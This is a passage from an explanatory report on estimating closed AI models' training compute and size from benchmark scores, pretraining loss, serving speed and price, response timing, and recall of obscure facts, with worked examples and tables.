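4. Cross-validate the result by leaving out some of the scores and checking that the fitted values remain reasonable.
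5. Combine the estimate with any other evidence about the developer's computing resources.

An S-shape makes sense because scores can't rise above 100% and rarely fall below the level of guessing. One version of the curve is:

s = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here s is the score, x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, g is the score from guessing, m is the middle of the curve and k is its steepness. Solving for x gives:

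x = m + (1/k) × ln((s − g) / (1 − s))

Suppose a multiple-choice test with four options has g = 0.25, and the fit gives m = 24 and k = 2 (invented values). A rise in score from 70% to 72% then increases the compute estimate by only 14%, from 1.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Near the top of the curve, a rise from 95% to 97% increases it by 86%, from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A near-perfect score is therefore a poor guide to a model's compute, and an estimate needs several benchmarks, including hard ones.

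Epoch AI also recommends limiting the fit to models of similar algorithmic efficiency, meaning the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. For leading models of 2024, it calibrated only on models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or more so. Including older, less efficient models would have raised the compute estimate for every score.

Estimating size from compute also requires a guess at the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, that means 600B active parameters if Anthropic trained the model on 10T tokens, but 200B if it used 30T. If the model is a mixture of experts, outsiders can't infer its total size from the scores.

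### Estimates drift upwards as the calibration set ages

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less compute, for example by filtering their data better or improving the architecture. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year and the calibration models are t years older than the closed model, the compute estimate will be too high by a factor of rᵗ.

For example, suppose efficiency improves threefold a year and a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. A year earlier, developers would have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach the same scores. An outsider who calibrates on models from that earlier year will therefore estimate 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the true value.

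| Yearly efficiency gain | Set 6 months old | Set 1 year old | Set 2 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 1.4× too high | 1.9× too high | 3.6× too high |
| 3× | 1.7× too high | 3× too high | 9× too high |
| 10× | 3.2× too high | 10× too high | 100× too high |

The first row comes from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year.

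It is hard to know whether this rate applies to leading models. The largest runs in the experiment used 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is fifty million times that. Some methods help more as models grow. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with made-up numbers, in which a mixture of experts improves efficiency by 1.1× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4× at 10²⁵. But Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare. Estimates based on the scores of released models can exceed tenfold a year, partly because they include gains from reasoning training and training aimed at the tests.

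An outsider could correct the estimate by dividing it by rᵗ. But if r might be anything from 1.9 to 10, the correction for a one-year-old set is uncertain by a factor of five. Using newer calibration models is better, such as Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 from June 2026, whose pretraining compute anyone can calculate from its published size and token count. Even a new set can act like an old one, because most models of known compute come from open-weight developers. If a closed lab's methods are six months ahead of theirs, a new calibration set has the same error as one that is six months old.

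### Reasoning, distillation and training for the tests

Post-training has further weakened the link between scores and compute. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

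*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that 22-point gain, which would take almost four years at 6 points a year, came from reinforcement learning. Someone who used a curve fitted to models without reasoning would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had pretrained o3 with vastly more compute than GPT-4o.

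Distillation causes a similar error. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can then score better than its own training compute would suggest, because its scores partly reflect the compute that went into the larger model.

Developers can also train on material that resembles the benchmarks, and benchmark questions sometimes end up in training data. How much this raises scores varies by benchmark. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on its other capability metrics, but found no acceleration in an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows a model five attempts and no external tools. It suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks like these. If different benchmarks give very different compute estimates for the same model, targeted training is a likely reason, and averaging the estimates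 won't remove the error.

### Using imputed values, and the danger of reusing them

When Epoch AI compared training compute in China and elsewhere, using data up to January 2025, its database had no compute figures for some of the most important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it imputed values for 11 models. It found that the compute of the largest language models had grown by 2.9× a year in China since late 2021 and by 4.8× a year elsewhere since 2018. Epoch AI described the 11 estimates as more speculative than most of its others, and reported that including them made no noticeable difference to the result.

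That isn't strong evidence that the estimates were accurate. The final sample had 49 Chinese models and 60 others, and at 4.8× a year compute grows by almost five orders of magnitude in seven years. A threefold error in a few points would hardly change the trend's slope, but it matters a great deal when estimating a single model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rough agreement with Amodei's remark about its cost is somewhat reassuring, though it could be partly luck.

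Epoch AI warns that analysts should exclude imputed compute values from any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, and its database labels the estimation method so that they can. Including these values would make the reasoning circular, because they come from the fitted curve relating compute to scores. The resulting data points fall on or near that curve and make compute look like a better predictor of scores than it is.

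Reusing imputed values would also hide efficiency gains. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as those used for the models in the calibration set. The imputed value will be 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an analyst who plots the model's score against that figure will see no efficiency gain. In a study of compute over time, such as the one on China, the same error would make compute appear to grow faster than it did.

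### OpenAI's published loss record

Test scores reflect both pretraining and post-training, whereas pretraining loss measures only pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate this loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and a lower loss is better. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, its loss on them would be (0.69 + 0.11 + 0.22) / 3 ≈ 0.34.

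In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's perplexity measurements for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards.

Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to loss over time and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

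The exact multiple is uncertain because few models come after the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. Techkoll also reports that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as chains of reasoning, and that getting better at this can raise scores while loss barely changes.

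Anthropic published its own loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. This gives it an advantage over test scores for estimating pretraining compute. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much scores change for reasons other than pretraining, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose base versions had the same loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is about half the rate at which the best open-weight models improved, so attributing all of their improvement to pretraining would greatly overstate its effect.

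### Why loss cannot separate compute from better methods

For models trained with one set of methods, loss usually falls with compute along a predictable curve. Adding a factor for better methods gives, as an approximation:

L = E + A × (M × C)^(−a)

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A and a are fitted constants. C is training compute, and M is the efficiency of the developer's methods relative to a baseline. Compute and efficiency appear only as the product M × C, often called effective compute, so a loss figure can at best determine that product.

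If a = 0.1 and the removable part of the loss, L − E, falls by 20%, effective compute must have risen by a factor of 9.3. The developer could have used 9.3 times as much compute with the same methods, the same compute with methods 9.3 times as efficient, or about three times as much compute with methods about three times as efficient. The result is very sensitive to a. The factor is 24 if a = 0.07 and 4.4 if a = 0.15. The loss graph in OpenAI's GPT-4 report shows only relative compute, so it doesn't help to fix an absolute scale.

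The break in early 2026 has the same ambiguity. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that several ordinary causes could have coincided. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had plenty of unused computing capacity for training larger models. This is plausible, but it combines a rise in C with a rise in M, and outsiders can't tell from the loss record how much each contributed.

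Loss is more useful when two models have nearly the same value and one of them has an independent compute estimate. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. The hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 in the previous section was 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If OpenAI's methods became three times as efficient in the year or so between the two models, GPT-5.5 would have needed about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining. The estimate would be 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with a 1.9× gain and 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a 10× gain.

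The error in the GPT-4.5 estimate also carries over to these figures. Developers often "overtrain" a model, which means they train a smaller model on far more text than would give the lowest loss for the compute, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Patel and Han write that leading models are overtrained by up to 100 times. If OpenAI overtrained GPT-5.5 more than GPT-4.5, it would have needed more compute to reach the same loss, and these figures would also be too low for that reason. Overtraining also means that two models with equal loss can have very different parameter counts.

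Differences between tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, can also distort the comparison. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also have similar losses, but OpenAI changed its tokenizer between them. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse at predicting the text as a whole. OpenAI's record may not correct for this.

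Another concern is that OpenAI measured loss only on code, which newer models train on more heavily. Ivanov's results barely changed between code, web text and a mixture of other data, which suggests that this concern matters less. According to Techkoll, METR says the OpenAI and Anthropic curves are not directly comparable because they use different test data.

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would largely resolve the ambiguity, because any difference in loss between models with the same training compute would have to come from something else.

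## Estimating parameter count from response speed and price

Other things being equal, a model with more parameters generates text more slowly and costs more to run. Outsiders can therefore try to estimate a closed model's size by timing its responses and looking up its price. But speed and price also depend on the developer's chips, software and profit margin, which are rarely public.

### The memory-bandwidth bound

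A language model generates one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip must move the weights from its memory to its arithmetic units, which usually takes far longer than the arithmetic. For example, a dense model with 70B parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) per weight, takes up 70 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, according to *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a guide from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Reading the weights therefore takes 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.07 milliseconds.

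If the chip is working on a single response, it can't produce a token faster than it can read the active weights. So

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per weight)

and, turned round,

active parameters ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (tokens per second × bytes per weight).

When several chips share the work, each reads only its own part of the weights, so the limit rises in proportion to the number of chips. The table gives the limit for a closed model that produces 100 tokens per second.

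| Hardware | Memory bandwidth | Limit with 8-bit weights | Limit with 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 34B | 67B |
| One H200 | 4.8 TB/s | 48B | 96B |
| One B200 | 8 TB/s | 80B | 160B |
| Eight B200s | 64 TB/s | 640B | 1.3T |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 576 TB/s | 5.8T | 11.5T |

The limit applies only to output. A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, reading the weights once for many of them, so an outsider should start timing when the first token of the answer arrives.

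An outsider who doesn't know the number of chips can't get much from this table, since the limit for a rack is 72 times the limit for one chip. In practice, though, developers can't keep gaining speed by adding chips, because the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, modelled this for a dense model on n chips:

time per token ≈ layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√n − 1) + (parameters × bytes per weight) ÷ (n × memory bandwidth)

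Adding chips increases the first term, the time for four exchanges per layer, and reduces the second, the time to read the weights. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and with 16-bit weights it runs fastest on about 26 H100s. The exchanges then take 2.6 milliseconds and reading the weights takes 1.6 milliseconds, which gives 234 tokens per second, compared with about 620 if memory bandwidth were the only limit.

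Erdil also used this model to derive a rule of thumb that a dense model's speed falls with the square root of its size. Google's timings for three of its PaLM models fit the rule well. The models, with 8B, 62B and 540B parameters, took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. On Nvidia chips in 2024, Llama 3 8B reached about 400 tokens per second, so the rule predicts 135 for a 70B model. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips reached about 150.

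Under the rule, estimated size is inversely proportional to the square of speed. A dense model served at 100 tokens per second would have about 8B × (400 ÷ 100)² = 128B parameters. If the developer could have served it twice as fast, the true figure would be about 32B.

Real systems on newer hardware fall well short of the bound. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a similar model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The systems achieved about 30% of peak memory bandwidth, and each pass through the model took an extra 5 milliseconds for communication, scheduling and similar overhead. At one token per pass, that overhead alone would limit even a tiny model to 200 tokens per second.

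### From price to size

Serving one user at a time would be very expensive, so providers process many users' requests in a batch. Each reading of the weights then produces a token for every user. The cost per token is the price of a chip-hour divided by the number of tokens the chip serves in that hour.

SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* has measurements for a model of known size, with 1T total and 32B active parameters. When each user receives 50 tokens per second, one B200 processes 3,449 tokens per second across all users, or 12.4 million an hour. At $1.73 per chip-hour, that comes to $0.14 per million tokens. This counts input and output tokens together, in a ratio of eight to one.

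A provider that charges less than this loses money on the chips. To get from a closed model's price to its size, an outsider also has to guess the margin, here meaning the share of the price that doesn't pay for chips:

active parameters ≈ 32B × price × (1 − margin) ÷ $0.14

This estimate assumes that cost is proportional to the number of active parameters, and that the closed model runs at the same speed on the same hardware with the same mix of input and output. Suppose the closed model's price for that mix is $2.80 per million tokens (an invented figure). A 50% margin implies 320B active parameters, and a 90% margin implies 64B.

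There is little evidence on margins. Epoch AI estimated revenue and running costs for everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its flagship model. Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin* reports those estimates as $6.1 billion in revenue and $3.2 billion in inference compute costs between August and December 2025, a margin of 48% in the sense used here. These totals include ChatGPT, which has free users, so the margin on API sales alone was probably higher.

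Margins on individual models can be much larger. Erdil calculated that if the leaks about GPT-4's architecture are right, a provider could serve it on H100s for about $4.53 per million output tokens. OpenAI was still charging $60 in late 2024. Someone who assumed a 50% margin would have estimated the cost at $30 and the size at almost seven times the leaked figure.

### How much each assumption matters

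The first four rows below show how the limit from speed changes, and the last two how an estimate from price changes.

| Assumption | Change | Effect on the size |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 8-bit to 4-bit weights | 2× higher |
| Speculative decoding | 1 to 3 tokens per pass | 3× higher |
| Chip generation | H100 to B200 | 2.4× higher |
| Number of chips | 8 to 72 | 9× higher |
| Batch size | Large to small (30 to 150 tokens/s per user) | 10× lower |
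| Margin | 50% to 90% | 5× lower |

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. Reading the weights once can then produce several tokens, so the simple limit no longer holds. Erdil estimated that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at roughly the same cost, and Epoch AI puts the gain from current methods at about 3×. Epoch AI thinks most major providers use speculative decoding, so an outsider should multiply the limit by about three to be safe.

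These errors multiply. If an outsider assumes H100s, 8-bit weights and no speculative decoding, but the developer uses B200s, 4-bit weights and three tokens per pass, the limit will be 14 times too low.

Batch size matters most for price. A larger batch shares each read of the weights among more users, which lowers the cost per token, but each user's tokens arrive more slowly. SemiAnalysis found that Kimi K2.6 on a B200 cost $0.10 per million tokens at 30 tokens per second per user and $0.99 at 150. Comparing prices without matching speeds can therefore produce a tenfold error on its own.

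Long prompts complicate both methods because the chips must also read the KV cache, which stores results for each user's earlier tokens. In Erdil's example, Mistral Large 2 has 244 gigabytes of weights, and a user with a 100,000-token prompt adds 36 gigabytes of cache. With more than about seven such users in a batch, the chips spend more time reading the caches than the weights. Short prompts are therefore better for estimating size.

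How much the chip affects cost varies a lot. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* compares five recent chips at 50 tokens per second per user and finds costs of $0.11 to $0.18 per million tokens. But in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T*, a million tokens cost $1.03 on the MI300X, an older AMD chip, and $0.23 on the B200. Chip prices are uncertain too. SemiAnalysis uses $1.73 to $2.60 per hour for a B200, while the cloud company GMI Cloud charges $4.00.

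Prices also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Part of the drop comes from smaller models and part from cheaper serving, so an outsider can't attribute the whole price difference between an old model and a new one to size.

### Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

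The best-known use of these methods is Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, which Epoch AI published in December 2024. Erdil argued that leading models were roughly a tenth the size of GPT-4, based on the leaked figure of 1.8T parameters for GPT-4.

OpenAI served GPT-4 Turbo at up to about 55 tokens per second and charged $30 per million output tokens. It served GPT-4o at 100–150 tokens per second and charged $10. Erdil assumed that an H200 cost $3 an hour and calculated the speeds and costs at which OpenAI could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. A version about an eighth of GPT-4's size could comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second at a plausible cost. Erdil therefore estimated that GPT-4o had around 200B total parameters, but said the estimate "could easily be off by a factor of 2".

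Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran at about 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million output tokens. With a very efficient setup, Anthropic could have served a model as large as GPT-4 at that speed and price and broken even. Erdil assumed that Anthropic made a substantial profit, concluded that the model was smaller, and guessed 400B parameters. The estimate from test scores in the previous section implies 200B to 600B active parameters. The guess falls within that range, but the range is too wide to be much of a check.

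The claim that GPT-4o was much smaller than GPT-4 is more convincing than either number. OpenAI made both models, and GPT-4o was faster and cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and the 123B Mistral Large 2, also outperformed the original GPT-4, which independently supports the claim. But the 200B figure also depends on GPT-4o having the same proportions as GPT-4. If GPT-4o activated a smaller share of its weights for each token, it could have had many more in total, and a margin of a factor of two seems too narrow to cover that possibility.

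Erdil didn't expect the shrinking to continue, and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Nobody outside the labs can check this prediction for closed models. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had built GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5, but did not give a parameter count for either. In May 2026 it wrote that little was known about the architecture of closed frontier models, and used Kimi K2.6 as a stand-in to estimate how many tokens the world's chips could produce. Among open-weight models, the trend has reversed. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8T total parameters, well above the leaked figure for GPT-4.

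### Tests on models of known size

Many companies serve the same open-weight models, so an outsider can see how much speed and price vary for a model of fixed size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117B total and 5.1B active parameters. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models and the companies that serve them, compared 16 providers of the model. The fastest, Cerebras, produced 1,647 tokens per second, about 30 times as many as the slowest. Prices varied by a factor of up to 8.9.

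Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq design their own chips for fast responses, which explains some of the spread in speed. But Fireworks, which uses GPUs, still reached 615 tokens per second, 11 times the slowest speed. That figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, which tested the same model at a lower reasoning setting.

The memory-bandwidth bound is correct at these speeds but very loose. Assuming one B200 and 4-bit weights, the slowest provider's speed gives an upper limit of about 290B active parameters, 57 times the true figure, and Fireworks' speed gives 26B, five times the true figure. An outsider can choose the fastest of many providers for an open-weight model, but a closed model usually has only a few, and perhaps none of them is trying to serve it as fast as possible.

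Kimi models show a similar spread. The provider Baseten reported more than 340 tokens per second for Kimi K2.5 in February 2026, and Aigazine put the gap between the fastest and slowest of eight providers at 330 tokens per second. For Kimi K2.6, DeepInfra's comparison ranks Clarifai first at 157 tokens per second and Fireworks second at 69. Prices for K2.6 are much closer together, differing by at most 2.2× according to Artificial Analysis.

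A size estimate can still be wrong when providers charge similar prices. In DeepInfra's comparison, the cheapest provider of Kimi K2.6 charged $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.80 per million output tokens, which averages $0.84 per million tokens with eight input tokens for each output token. An outsider who assumed a 50% margin would put the cost at $0.42, three times SemiAnalysis' $0.14, and would estimate 96B active parameters instead of 32B. One likely reason is that the benchmark keeps every chip busy, while a real provider also pays for chips that sit idle when demand is low.

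Comparing two closed models from the same developer avoids some of these problems, but developers now sell the same model at several speeds. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro took 38.6 minutes per task and its High Speed version took 16.3, with the same intelligence score. Among closed developers, Anthropic launched a fast tier for Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI offered a coding model at 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, according to mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference*.

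Software alone can make a large difference to response speed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, a program that served the 744B GLM-5 at up to 500 tokens per second per user on a single B200 server, about three times the speed of a rack of newer chips running conventional software. If a closed model's speed tripled overnight, new software could explain the change as well as a smaller model could.

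### Why speed and price reveal little about total size

When a mixture of experts generates a single response, the bound applies only to its active parameters. In a batch, different users' tokens go to different experts. If every expert is equally likely to be chosen, Erdil's formula for the share that the chips must read is

share = 1 − (1 − k/E)^B

where k is the number of experts each token uses, E is the number available and B is the batch size. For MAI-Base-1, with 8 of 512, the chips read 1.6% of the experts for one user, 63% for 64 users and 98% for 256. With commercial batch sizes, then, they read nearly the whole model on every pass.

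Even then, speed need not depend much on total size, because the developer can spread the experts over more chips. Erdil found that this requires little extra communication. If the developer doubles the number of experts, the number of chips and the number of users in the batch, each chip reads as much data and serves as many users as before, so speed and cost per token hardly change. Active size, by contrast, adds to the cost of each token, because every token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter however many chips share the work.

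Even on fixed hardware, a model's total size has a limited effect on its speed. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes with 4-bit weights. At 30% of peak bandwidth, a GB200 rack reads that in 2.9 milliseconds, and the overhead adds another 5. If the model had twice as many total parameters, each pass would take 10.8 milliseconds instead of 7.9, so its speed would fall by about a quarter, far less than the differences between providers.

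SemiAnalysis' cost measurements also show how weak the link is between total size and serving cost. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6T total parameters and GLM-5.2 has 744B, yet GLM-5.2 cost about twice as much to serve in tests with long prompts on the same chips, with the same software and number format. The one firm constraint on total size is that the weights must fit in memory, and a single GB200 rack has room for about 27T parameters at 4 bits each. Outsiders have to estimate the total from other evidence, such as how many obscure facts the model can recall.

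### What response times reveal about design

Response timing has produced firmer results about how closed models work than about how large they are. For example, it can reveal prompt caching, in which a provider stores the results of processing a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for this in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times, then timed the response to a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. For each test, they compared 250 of these timings with 250 for entirely new prompts.

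Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. One of the models was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose architecture OpenAI had not disclosed. It turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Models of this kind can be encoders, in which every token takes in information from the whole text, or decoders, in which each token takes in information only from earlier ones. If the ending of a text changes, an encoder has to process everything again, but a decoder can reuse its results for the unchanged part. OpenAI's model responded faster to prompts that shared only their beginning with an earlier prompt, so the researchers concluded that it was a decoder, assuming it was a Transformer. They also confirmed that its output changed with the ending, which showed that OpenAI was not simply returning a stored answer.

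A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Gu and colleagues found no difference in response times for DeepSeek's API, even though its output indicated that it was using cached results. Providers can also hide caching by delaying the faster responses. The method doesn't help estimate a model's size, since the researchers found no clear relationship between size and how easily they could detect caching.

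In 2026 Epoch AI used timing to study how closed models handle long prompts. It sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, turned reasoning off, asked for a one-word answer and measured the time to the first token. It then fitted the curve

time = α + βx + γx²

where x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. With full attention, every token attends to all earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the length and γ is positive. Many recent open-weight models reduce this cost. Kimi K3, for instance, has three layers with a cheaper, linear form of attention for each layer with full attention.

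| Model | β | γ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.5 | 11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.1 | −0.2 |

All three OpenAI models have a clear quadratic term, while Claude Sonnet 5's is indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that Anthropic relies much less on full attention. The timings for Claude Opus 5 looked similar to Sonnet's but were too noisy to be conclusive. Prices fit the same pattern, since OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-5.6 prompts above 272,000 tokens and Anthropic charges the same rate at any length.

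The linear term β hints at the number of active parameters, which largely determines the arithmetic for each prompt token. Sol's β is 2.1 times Terra's. If OpenAI ran both models on the same number of identical chips with equal efficiency, Sol would have roughly twice as many active parameters. But OpenAI may well give its larger model more chips, in which case the ratio of active parameters would be higher.

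Repeating the test on successive versions can reveal a change that the developer hasn't announced. Epoch AI found a quadratic term 59% smaller for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol. The newer model was a second slower on prompts of 50,000 tokens and about two seconds faster at 850,000. OpenAI could have changed the attention design or the way it serves long prompts, but the timings alone aren't enough to tell which.

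## Estimating parameter count from what a model has memorised

A model can reliably give the founding year of a small town in Maine only if the date was in its training data and is stored in its weights, because it can't work out the year as it could a sum it has never seen. Each parameter can hold only a limited amount of information, so a model that recalls very many obscure facts must have very many parameters. An outsider can test this recall with questions through the API. Unlike an estimate from speed or price, the result doesn't depend on the developer's chips or profit margin.

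### How much a parameter can store

Researchers measure stored knowledge in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2025), measured how much factual knowledge models retained from controlled datasets and found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter, even with weights stored at 8 bits each. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites a later measurement of about 3.6 bits and works with a range of 2 to 4. (This is Bojie Li of the company Pine AI, and "Li" below always means him.)

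If a town's founding year could be any year from 1500 to 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, and picking one takes about 9 bits. In general,

parameters ≥ facts × bits per fact ÷ bits per parameter

At 2 bits per parameter, a billion such dates would need at least 4.5B parameters.

An outsider can't apply this formula directly, because nobody can count all the facts in a model. A test of 1,400 questions at 9 bits each covers only 12,600 bits, which about 6,300 parameters could hold. The test is useful only as a sample, since a model that answers most of the obscure questions probably also recalls a vast number of other equally obscure facts. The outsider needs a calibration set, as with ordinary test scores, to find out what size of model usually reaches a given score. The capacity limit explains why the method could work but isn't used in the calculation.

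### Li's seven tiers of questions

Li's test has 200 short questions in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones. A model can only write questions about facts it has stored, so Li took most of the hard ones from Wikidata, a public database, and from records of computer scientists and their publications. For full marks on a question about a researcher, the model must name the person's field and a paper, system, institution or co-author. Naming only the field correctly earns half a mark.

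Li sorted the questions into tiers using six reference models of increasing size. A question is in tier 3, for example, if the 32B Qwen 3 model answered it and the 7B Qwen 2.5 model did not. Tier 7 holds the questions that none of the six could answer. Li dropped the questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong, about 15% of the total, because their answers were probably ambiguous.

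| Tier | Smallest reference model to answer | Example | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway | 97% | 100% |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Composer of the Enigma Variations | 96% | 100% |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 51% | 99% |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 26% | 96% |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1T) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 3% | 95% |
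| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Field of the researcher Jeffrey Helt | 1% | 67% |
| 7 | None | Country of Tadekho Hill | 1% | 20% |

A model's overall score is the unweighted average of its seven tier scores. Llama 3.1 8B scores 39.2% and GPT-5.5 scores 82.6%. Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026), the documentation for the public code, puts the cost of running the test at $0.10 to $3 per model.

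### From a score to a size

In the revised version of the paper, Li fits a straight line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with between 135M and 1.6T parameters:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N)

Here N is the total parameter count in billions. A model with ten times as many parameters scores 15.9 points higher on average, and doubling the size adds 4.8 points. Solving for N gives

N = 10^((score − 0.242) ÷ 0.159)

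For GPT-5.5, the exponent is (0.826 − 0.242) ÷ 0.159 = 3.67, so N is about 4,700B, or 4.7T.

To measure the error, Li removed each open-weight model in turn, refitted the line to the others and used it to estimate the removed model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimates were within 2× of the true size for 72% of the models and within 3× for 86%. The 90% interval is a factor of about 3.2 each way, so the range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5T to 15.1T parameters. One extra point on the score raises the estimate by 16%, and five points double it.

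For a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the line estimates total size rather than active size. Among the 41 MoE models in the calibration set, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters explain 41%. This makes sense if training spreads facts across all the experts, including those that any one token skips. But the gap overstates the advantage of total parameters, because the models' active sizes fall within a narrow range, which limits how much of the variation active size can explain. In the first version of the paper, using active instead of total parameters raised the median error only from 1.49× to 1.69×. Even so, this is one of the few kinds of evidence about total size, which response speed reveals very little about.

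Size estimates based on memorised facts also drift upwards more slowly than those based on ordinary test scores as the calibration set ages. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Li found that models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. On the memorisation test they gained only 0.09 points a month, which would inflate a size estimate by about 17% a year. Developers have found ways to fit more reasoning ability into a small model, but apparently not many more facts. Models of a given size could start to memorise fewer obscure facts if developers train them on less web text and more synthetic data, since a model can't memorise facts missing from its training data.

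### The dispute over GPT-5.5

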